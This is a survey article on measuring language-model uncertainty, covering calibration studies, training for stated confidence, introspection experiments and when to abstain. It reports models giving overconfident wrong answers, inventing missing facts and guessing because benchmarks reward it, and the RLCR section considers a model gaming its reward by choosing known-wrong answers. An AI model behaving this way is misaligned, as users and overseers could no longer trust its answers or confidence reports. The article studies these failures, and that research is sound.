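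The ranking of the methods changes with the task. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on TriviaQA, Deg, EigV and semantic entropy all had an AUROC of 0.70, and sequence probability had 0.68. On programming problems, average token probability scored 0.64 and Deg 0.55, though each figure has a margin of error of about 0.04. Deg may have scored lower because tools for comparing sentences are bad at recognising when two programs do the same thing. On school mathematics, where the model answered without intermediate reasoning and was nearly always wrong, most of the methods scored below 0.5.

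*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, April 2026) gives a different ranking. The researchers tested 16 methods on four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and on GPT-4.1. They measured how much accuracy improves as a user rejects the least certain answers, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect rejection. On clear questions with one right answer, semantic density scored highest, at 0.64. Semantic entropy scored 0.59, sequence probability and EigV each scored 0.58, and Deg came thirteenth with 0.56.

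No method performs best in every setting. A developer who has only text can reasonably use EigV or semantic entropy, and one who also has token probabilities may gain something from a hybrid. Sequence probability needs no extra samples, yet it is surprisingly hard to beat. Probes are attractive for a developer who has access to the model and graded answers like those the probe will be used on. Most of this evidence comes from models much smaller than the leading ones, and Goloburda and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write long chains of steps before answering.

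### Errors that every sample repeats

Sampling detects errors that vary from one answer to the next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for a date, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different wrong dates, so any method that measures agreement would flag them. If a model has learned a common misconception, all ten samples may repeat it, which makes the semantic entropy zero. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't address such errors.

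Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude that hallucination detectors detect consistency rather than correctness. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to known medical mistakes, after controlling for each model's medical knowledge ($p = 0.036$). Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict vulnerability to mistakes about it ($p = 0.66$). A hospital that chose the most consistent model could therefore end up with more of the errors that repeated sampling can't reveal.

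One response is to rephrase the question and put it to other models, as well as varying the random seed. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes a method called SAC3 that does this. It should catch errors that depend on the phrasing or are peculiar to one model, but it won't catch a falsehood that all the models learned from the same sources.

A model's hidden state might also help measure its uncertainty. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a small Qwen model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agree on a wrong result, but its hidden state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty. This is only a single case, but it fits their finding that internal features help most with confident errors.

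### Questions with several right answers

Disagreement between samples can also be harmless, because some questions have several plausible answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two medical questions. Asked which hormone is missing in type 1 diabetes, a model should always answer "insulin", but asked for a drug for type 2 diabetes, it could name metformin, a sulfonylurea or several others.

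One definition of epistemic uncertainty is the KL divergence from the true distribution of answers $p^*$ to the model's distribution $p$. If there is only one right answer, this reduces to $-\log p(\text{right answer})$, and the entropy of the model's sampled answers is a good guide to it. When no answer has more than 50% probability, neither does the right one, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 1 bit. When nearly all the samples agree, the model is confident but may be wrong, though a model with a low average log loss can't be confidently wrong often.

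The link breaks when there are several right answers. One of their questions asks for a component of the fire triangle. Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distribution from how often facts occur together in text, and got 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. Here are two possible models:

| Probabilities for heat, fuel and oxygen | Entropy | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 35%, 36%, 29% | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
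| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.16 bits | 2.75 bits |

Entropy ranks the two models in the wrong order. Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula based only on a model's answer distribution can solve this, because any distribution a model produces might match the truth exactly or be far from it. Ensembles have the same problem. If each member is certain of a different answer, the members disagree as much as possible, but their average is exactly right if all the answers are equally likely. On two new datasets of such questions, the performance of agreement methods, ensembles and methods that use the model's internal states fell nearly to chance.

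That result has a narrow scope. The second model in the table nearly always answers "heat", which is a correct answer. Its epistemic uncertainty is high because it has not learned the range of answers, which matters to a doctor comparing drugs but not to someone who needs one correct example.

Goloburda and colleagues tested the other case, in which any valid answer counts as right. They started from questions with several answers and used GPT-5 to rewrite each in three ways, with people checking the results. A set of three might read:

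- **One right answer:** "Which faction fought for Charles I in the English Civil War?"
- **Several right answers:** "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
- **Unclear:** "Which faction fought for the king in the war?"

They made 539 such sets. For the unclear questions, only a request for clarification counted as correct. The table gives the rejection score for some of the methods, averaged over the five models.

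| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| EigV | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 | 0.392 |
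| Deg | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |

Every method's performance dropped, but none fell close to zero, so the uncertainty scores still help find wrong answers when a question has several right ones. Semantic density lost its entire lead. On the full mixture, grouping answers by meaning gave no advantage over the entropy of the answer strings.

Uncertainty scores are too high for questions with several right answers, because a model that divides its probability evenly among $N$ valid answers gives each only $1/N$. The scores are too low for unclear questions, because the models almost never asked what the user meant. They chose one interpretation and answered it consistently, so their scores were lower than on questions they got wrong. A developer who raises the threshold for flagging an answer as uncertain, to allow for varied right answers, will therefore miss more of the unclear questions.

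### Sampling settings and noisy labels

Semantic entropy depends on the sampling temperature. Herbold and Lemmerich observe in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) that changing the temperature in effect changes the language model, and that researchers have little understanding of how sampling affects uncertainty estimates. Suppose the choice between "Paris" and "Lyon" depends on one token, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they become 98.8% and 1.2%, and the entropy falls from 0.47 to 0.10 bits. At 2 they become 75% and 25%, and the entropy rises to 0.81 bits. Farquhar and colleagues did not find their results very sensitive to the details of sampling, which is plausible for AUROC because it depends only on the order of the scores, but an alarm threshold set at one temperature would still be wrong at another.

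The benchmarks also depend on a person or program to judge which answers are right. Liang and colleagues complain that papers often don't specify how answers are judged. Some papers require an exact match with a reference answer and others accept any answer with the same meaning, yet researchers compare the resulting scores as if they measured the same thing.

Even random grading errors can lower a method's measured performance. Suppose a method perfectly separates 70 right answers from 30 wrong ones, but the grader mislabels 10% of each group. The answers graded right then include 63 right and 3 wrong, the answers graded wrong include 27 wrong and 7 right, and the measured AUROC drops from 1 to about 0.87. That drop would exceed most of the differences between the leading methods.

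Systematic errors in grading answers can change how uncertainty measures rank. If an exact-match rule marks long but correct answers as wrong, sequence probability looks better than it is, because it gives long answers low scores whether or not they are correct. Semantic entropy would look worse on the same answers because it correctly treats "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" as equivalent.

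## Whether language models can judge their own knowledge

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. Verbalised confidence, which a model states in words or as a number, requires only a single run and no access to token probabilities or hidden states. Its value depends on whether the model can accurately estimate how likely its answers are to be correct.

Psychologists have studied the same question in people since the 1970s under the name metacognitive monitoring. In a typical experiment, people answer a question and rate their confidence, and the researcher checks whether higher ratings go with right answers. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and they can mistake a familiar question for one they know the answer to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments from 1977 in which participants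 confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) finds that studies of language models disagree, with some reporting behaviour that resembles monitoring and others concluding that models are far from giving effective confidence judgments.

### Separating self-knowledge from skill

Psychologists call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity". AUROC measures it, but also rises with skill at the task, because a skilled model makes most of its errors on borderline cases, where any sensible confidence score would be low. A weak model also makes errors where its evidence seemed strong.

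Signal detection theory offers a correction. In one task that Servajean and Servajean used, a model reads a sentence and says whether someone has deleted a "the" from it. The theory assumes that each sentence gives the model some amount of evidence on a single scale, and that the evidence follows one bell curve for altered sentences and another for intact ones. Skill is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

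$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of altered sentences that the model flags, $F$ is the share of intact sentences that it flags, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations. $d'$ is 1 if $H$ is 69% and $F$ is 31%, and 2 if they are 84% and 16%.

Meta-d′ works backwards from the confidence ratings. It is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce ratings that separate right from wrong answers this well. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by $d'$, and a value of 1 means that the confidence uses all the information behind the answer. Here are three imaginary models:

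| Model | Accuracy | d′ | AUROC | Meta-d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69% | 1 | 0.66 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 84% | 2 | 0.80 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 84% | 2 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.5 |

By AUROC, B has better self-knowledge than A, and A and C are equal. By M-ratio, A and B both make full use of their evidence, while C loses half of its sensitivity. Calibration wouldn't reveal any of this, because a developer could recalibrate all three models without changing the order of each model's confidence scores.

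Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 this task and two others: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, and judging whether it came from speech or writing. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 sentences per task. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models had useful self-knowledge, but none used all of its evidence when rating its confidence. The correction can reverse a comparison, since DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on the positive-or-negative task than Mistral had on the speech-or-writing task, but a lower M-ratio.

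Meta-d′ suits questions with two possible answers and assumes that the evidence roughly follows bell curves. Recent work suggests that the M-ratio depends partly on skill. Most studies of language models use open-ended questions or offer more than two options, and report calibration and AUROC instead.

### Early promise and the effect of post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), the best-known early paper on this question, found that large models' answer probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering a question without listed options, whether they would get it right. These predictions worked well on the kinds of question used in training but were poorly calibrated on new tasks. The paper also introduced P(True), which later work on semantic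 entropy used as a baseline.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report then showed that the model was well calibrated before post-training and much less so afterwards. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the same pattern in six newer open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. On MMLU, post-training raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points but added 13 points to the ECE of the answer probabilities. Putting the question in the usual chat format added almost 3 more.

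They then showed each model an answer, either as its own earlier reply or as something the user had written, and asked how likely it was to be right. On average, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own. Their confidence therefore depended partly on who appeared to have written the answer, not only on the evidence for it. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence score may be a simple way to improve the score.

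Since then, some models' stated confidence has become much better calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. One set of questions gave a person's sex and an age they had already reached, then asked the model to guess their age at death and estimate the chance that the guess would be within a certain number of years. Official life tables supplied the true chances. Models that reason at length before answering had an average ECE of 4% on these questions, compared with 15% for ordinary chat models.

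The human pattern also appeared across the 11 models. They stated 34% confidence in guesses that had to be right to within a year, when the true chance was about 10%, but they were often underconfident on easy questions. The cause may not be psychological, since confidence that adjusts only partly to difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

### Three tests of leading models in 2026

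*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. Some questions needed spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something only a person who was there could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random with 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the guessing baseline. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, although it was newer than several models that did far better.

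The human comparison is less favourable to the models than it looks, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 82.7%. If each had stated their average accuracy as their confidence in every answer, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. Varying confidence from question to question cut the volunteer's score by half from those baselines, but Gemini's by only 28%. The near-tie is therefore not evidence that the two judge their own knowledge equally well, though a single volunteer is too few to support a general claim about people.

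In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), Sánchez asked models from six companies 41 questions, three times each, about an invented collection of financial documents. When given a folder of only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, averaged 98% confidence, and was right 83% of the time. A reviewer who checked only answers below 90% confidence would have caught none of its 21 errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated, with average confidence of about 92% and accuracy of 89%. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol's most confident answers still averaged 98% confidence and were right 81% of the time.

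The automatic grader sometimes marked correct answers wrong, for example when a model wrote "$8.4M" and the answer key had "$8.4 million", so the true gap is probably smaller than 15 points. The test also had only 41 questions, all from one company's researcher, which is not enough to establish how the models compare in general.

**Open problems in mathematics.** *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test. In August 2026, the researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. The model then worked on them until 1 September. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, the model had settled nine of the remaining 87, with computer-checked proofs.

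| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The model's average stated probability of solving a problem was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions across the 87 problems, but it solved nine (10.3%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have earned. Its ranking of the problems was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70.

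With only nine successes, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.1, and some of the problems shared a method of solution. Selecting problems with high forecasts also tends to select overestimates, so the model may be less overconfident about problems it would have rated lower. A mathematician could reasonably use the forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model will solve. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model often mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a complete proof.

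### Training a model to state its confidence

Part of the overconfidence comes from how developers train reasoning models. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a justified answer and a confident error costs nothing extra. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and the reward subtracts a Brier penalty:

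$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 90% confidence earns −0.81, while the same wrong answer at 10% earns −0.01.

One might worry that the model would learn to give answers that are certainly wrong, with 0% confidence, to avoid the penalty. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \left[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

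The model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence $q$ equal to $p$, the probability that its answer is right. Its expected reward is then $p^2$, so it also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Log loss would not work in place of the Brier penalty, because the model could earn more by choosing an answer it knows is wrong. With honest confidence, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an answer that is certain to be wrong would earn 0.

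Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. The table compares the untrained model, ordinary reinforcement learning and RLCR on similar questions and on six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
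|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53% | 40% | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37% | 46% | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3% | 21% | 0.68 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Calibration also improved on other subjects, but an ECE of 21% there is still poor.

The method can also have little effect. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model with a similar reward. After 437 steps, its average stated confidence was still between 91% and 93%, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The settings were only lightly tuned, but *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests a plausible cause: reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model produces. A model that almost never outputs 40% has very little chance to learn when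 40% would be right. Supervised training on target confidence values avoids this problem, and it reduced the 14-billion-parameter model's ECE to about 3% on familiar questions.

Metacognitive feedback has a different target. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, mainly reward a model when its stated confidence matches how consistently it gives the same answer across samples. The training works as follows:

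1. The model writes several responses to a question, with a confidence for each sentence.
2. The software measures how consistently the other samples support each sentence, and computes the share of sentences whose stated confidence comes close to that figure.
3. The model predicts this share for its own response.
4. Among responses that match better than average, the software strengthens the learning signal for those with more accurate predictions.

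When eight out of ten sentences match, the signal doubles if the model predicts 80% but grows by only 36% if it predicts 0%. The rewards also include smaller terms for correctness and ordinary calibration, because training a model only to match its confidence to its consistency would teach it to state high confidence in an error that it always repeats. The method improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning while preserving accuracy.

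### What trained confidence tracks

*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudever, 2026) found that a model's confidence can track its consistency more than its accuracy, even when it is trained only to predict accuracy. The researchers trained ten small open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the right option. The questions covered general science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from topics left out of training. Confidence, measured with a probe on each trained model, had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the confidence the models stated in words before this training.

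They then compared the trained confidence with the consistency of the answers, which is 1 if all the probability is on one option and 0 if it is spread evenly. For example, a model that puts 97% of the probability on one of four options and 1% on each of the others has a consistency of 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right, but its accuracy is 97% if that option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

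On new medical topics, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence was far too high on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy, but the test questions closely resembled the training questions. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, confidence again followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all the datasets, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency rather than accuracy.

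Confidence still correlated with accuracy on unfamiliar topics, because competent models are usually right when they are consistent. However, the ability to recognise confident errors did not transfer. The models seem to have learned which kinds of question they get wrong on familiar topics, but on new topics they could rely only on how consistent their answers were.

That limits what training for calibration can achieve. A developer who trains a model on medical and legal questions and then deploys it in engineering should not assume that answers it gives with 95% confidence will still be right 95% of the time. The figure may reflect little more than how likely the model is to repeat its answer, which repeated sampling can already measure. The experiment covered only small models answering without reasoning, so larger models that check their work may do better.

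Yax and colleagues argue that consistency is nonetheless a form of self-knowledge. A model has no direct access to the truth, and it may have learned a falsehood as firmly as a fact. People face the same problem, and a 2021 study found that their confidence in what they perceive also follows self-consistency more closely than accuracy. This defence of the term is reasonable, but self-knowledge in this sense is a weaker safeguard than the word suggests.

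### Whether a model has special access to itself

Philosophers call a way of knowing one's own states that other people lack "privileged access". For example, you can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself eat. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives an example of how a language model can appear to have such access. A model can write a sentence and then correctly report whether its sampling temperature was high or low, but anyone can make the same judgment from how odd the sentence is.

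One test of a model's self-knowledge is whether it predicts its own errors better than another model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's results on MMLU. Given only the questions, each model predicted the other's results about as well as its own. When the models were also given the answers being judged, Qwen predicted Llama's errors better than Llama did, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly.

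Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that testing whether a model predicts its own errors better than other models do can hide privileged access. Two models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a signal that predicts one model's errors also predicts another's well. They trained probes on the hidden states of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and compared them on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own hidden state then had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, which is evidence of a small amount of privileged information, and none in mathematics. This difference would make sense if models store different facts but can all recognize how difficult a mathematics problem is.

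Other experiments test whether models can notice their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, added known concepts to a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For the concept "all capitals", Lindsey subtracted the activations for ordinary text from those for text in capitals, then added the resulting pattern while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported one, and connected it with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, and Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

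Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reply in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the models may have detected only that something was unusual. They added a condition in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in this condition too, even with explicit instructions to distinguish the two. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) similarly found that models could detect an injection but not identify the concept. Singh and colleagues could not repeat their test on the Claude models, so their results do not refute Lindsey's cases of correct naming. They also note that even perfect detection would not prove introspection, since a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold.

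A threshold of that kind would be acceptable for uncertainty quantification if it were triggered when the model was wrong. But detecting an unusual pattern is different from detecting an error, because a false belief learned in ordinary training may not produce an unusual pattern inside the model. A developer who wants to catch such errors has more reason to consult a stronger model, or a source other than a model, than to ask the same model how sure it is.

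## Answering, abstaining, asking and stopping

A system with a confidence score can answer, decline, ask the user a question, pass the case to a person or stop a task halfway. The best choice depends on how likely the system is to be right and on how good or bad each outcome would be.

Take the simplest case, with only two options. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses $L$ points and silence scores 0. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

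$$p - (1-p)L$$

which is above zero only when $p > L/(1+L)$. Call this threshold $t$. Solving for the penalty gives $L = t/(1-t)$, so a system that loses $t/(1-t)$ points for each error should answer only when its confidence exceeds $t$. At $t = 0.75$ an error costs 3 points. With no penalty the threshold is zero, and any guess is worth making.

Suppose a calibrated model faces 100 questions, with 95% confidence in 40 of its answers, 80% in 30, 60% in 20 and 30% in the last 10. The table shows its expected score under four penalties:

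| Answers only above | Answered | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 23 | 77 | 54 | 8 | −130 |
| 50% | 90 | 16 | 74 | 58 | 26 | −70 |
| 75% | 70 | 8 | 62 | 54 | 38 | −10 |
| 90% | 40 | 2 | 38 | 36 | 32 | 20 |

The best threshold rises from 0% to 50%, 75% and 90% as the penalty grows.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on pattern recognition. Chow's rule assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and $d$ to a rejection, and rejects a case when the chance of error is above $d$. This is the same rule with $d = 1 - t$. For example, if a clerk's check costs a twentieth as much as a misread envelope, a zip-code reader following the rule sends every envelope below 95% confidence to a clerk.

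In selective prediction, researchers vary the confidence threshold for answering and plot the error rate among the answered questions against the share answered. In the table, the error rate falls from 23% to 5% as the share answered falls from 100% to 40%. Specialists call this share "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of a conformal prediction set. The curve depends only on how the confidence scores rank the answers, so it measures discrimination. Using a fixed threshold also requires calibration. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, a model that states 90% confidence should average 0.6 points per answer, but if it is right only 60% of the time, it loses an average of 0.6.

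Deferral adds a person, who can also be wrong. If the person is right with probability $q$ and their time costs $c$ points, handing over beats answering when

$$p < q - \frac{c}{1+L}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. If asking a person takes off 0.4 points and that person is right 90% of the time, the model should defer whenever its confidence is below 80%. But people often struggle with the same cases as the model. If the person is right only 60% of the time on the hard cases, deferring has an expected score of −1. Abstaining is then better than deferring, and it is also better than answering when the model's confidence is below 75%. Lin and colleagues note that methods that learn when to defer therefore include the expert's error rate in their objective.

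### Why language models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that language models give confident false answers because training produces errors and tests then reward guessing. The same team, Kalai and colleagues, published a later version in *Nature* in 2026.

The first half of the argument concerns pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It starts from a comparison between writing and judging. Imagine a test set in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as a judge of such statements. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of possible errors and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of valid statements, the judge accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The researchers prove that

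$$\text{error rate when writing} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate when judging} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total probability of those statements in the training text. They call a model with a small $\delta$ calibrated. This kind of calibration concerns the probabilities of texts, not whether an assistant's confidence matches how often it is right. Pretraining should make $\delta$ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the log loss.

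The next premise is that some facts follow no pattern. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates the same probability. Every date falls below the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects the true date along with the false ones and is wrong on half of the test set. The bound on the model's error rate is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, almost exactly how often a random date is wrong.

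To estimate how common such gaps are, the researchers use Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen exactly once estimates the probability that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about 20% of further birthday facts will concern people whose birthdays the text doesn't include. A pretrained model should therefore invent at least roughly 20% of birthdays, even if its training text contains no errors. It should seldom be wrong about capital cities, which the text mentions repeatedly.

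False answers are still avoidable after pretraining. A database of questions and answers that returns "I don't know" for any other question never produces a made-up answer, although it doesn't imitate the training text.

The second half of the argument is about why later training has not removed the problem. Developers choose between models, data and methods partly by their scores on well-known benchmarks. The researchers examined ten of these, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance may score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors may score 5 or 6. When errors carry no penalty, even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than not answering. A few specialised tests that penalise errors can't outweigh the many that don't.

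OpenAI's own web page about the paper, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, illustrates this with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

The o4-mini model has slightly higher accuracy but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Subtracting 1 point per error (the last column) reverses the ranking and puts both models below zero, so either would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

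Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks but stating the penalty in the instructions, which they call an open rubric. When they told GPT-5-mini and o4-mini that only right answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63% to 1.5% and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower score under the usual test was therefore due to its abstentions rather than to less knowledge.

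They then tried a simple way to reduce false answers on four leading models of the time. The model answers twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they conflict. The table gives the average score without and with this check:

| Model | Accuracy, rubric not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
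| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, while one who used the open rubric would adopt it.

### Objections to the argument

The statistical half is less about truth than it seems. It grew out of a 2024 result by Kalai and Vempala, and *Innovation* (2026) points out that their framework counts any statement that the source of documents can produce as a "fact". In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. The later papers define errors separately but assume that the training text contains none, so the theorem does not model misconceptions that the text repeats. These can add errors beyond the theorem's minimum rate.

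Rarity also doesn't explain why models have often invented academic references, since real ones usually appear several times, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does, which may be right but is a separate cause from rarity.

The argument about incentives is plausible, and the experiments support part of it by showing that the scoring rule changes which system looks better. But the proposed remedy depends on developers training different models if benchmarks change, which the experiments do not show.

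Stating the penalty isn't enough by itself either. When told the penalty was 3 or 9, all four models still scored below zero without the consistency check. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough, as the abstention rule predicts for an overconfident system. Models therefore need both better incentives and better confidence estimates.

Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. Classing every response as right, wrong or silent also leaves out hedged or partial answers. They also warn against scoring calibration alone, because a model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time has no calibration error, though most users would prefer that it not answer.

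### Questions that have no answer

SimpleQA's questions all have answers, but *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some of these questions rest on a false premise, and others ask about events after the model's training, depend on personal opinion or have no known answer. Others leave out necessary information. For example, a dog owner says that a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without saying what the dog weighs. The benchmark counted a response as abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for the missing detail or pointed out the problem.

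Results ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a medical set. Model size made hardly any difference. Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. Surprisingly, reasoning training reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average, and abstention declined even in mathematics and science, the subjects the training was meant to improve. Letting the models reason for longer raised accuracy but generally made abstention worse. When the researchers removed information needed to solve a mathematics problem, the reasoning models often made up the missing facts.

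Sometimes a model expressed doubt in its reasoning but not in its final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. In metacognitive terms, monitoring worked at least in part, but control failed. A likely cause is that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers does not reward a model for noticing that a problem has no answer. In a series of models saved at successive stages of training, the reinforcement learning stage was the one that reduced abstention.

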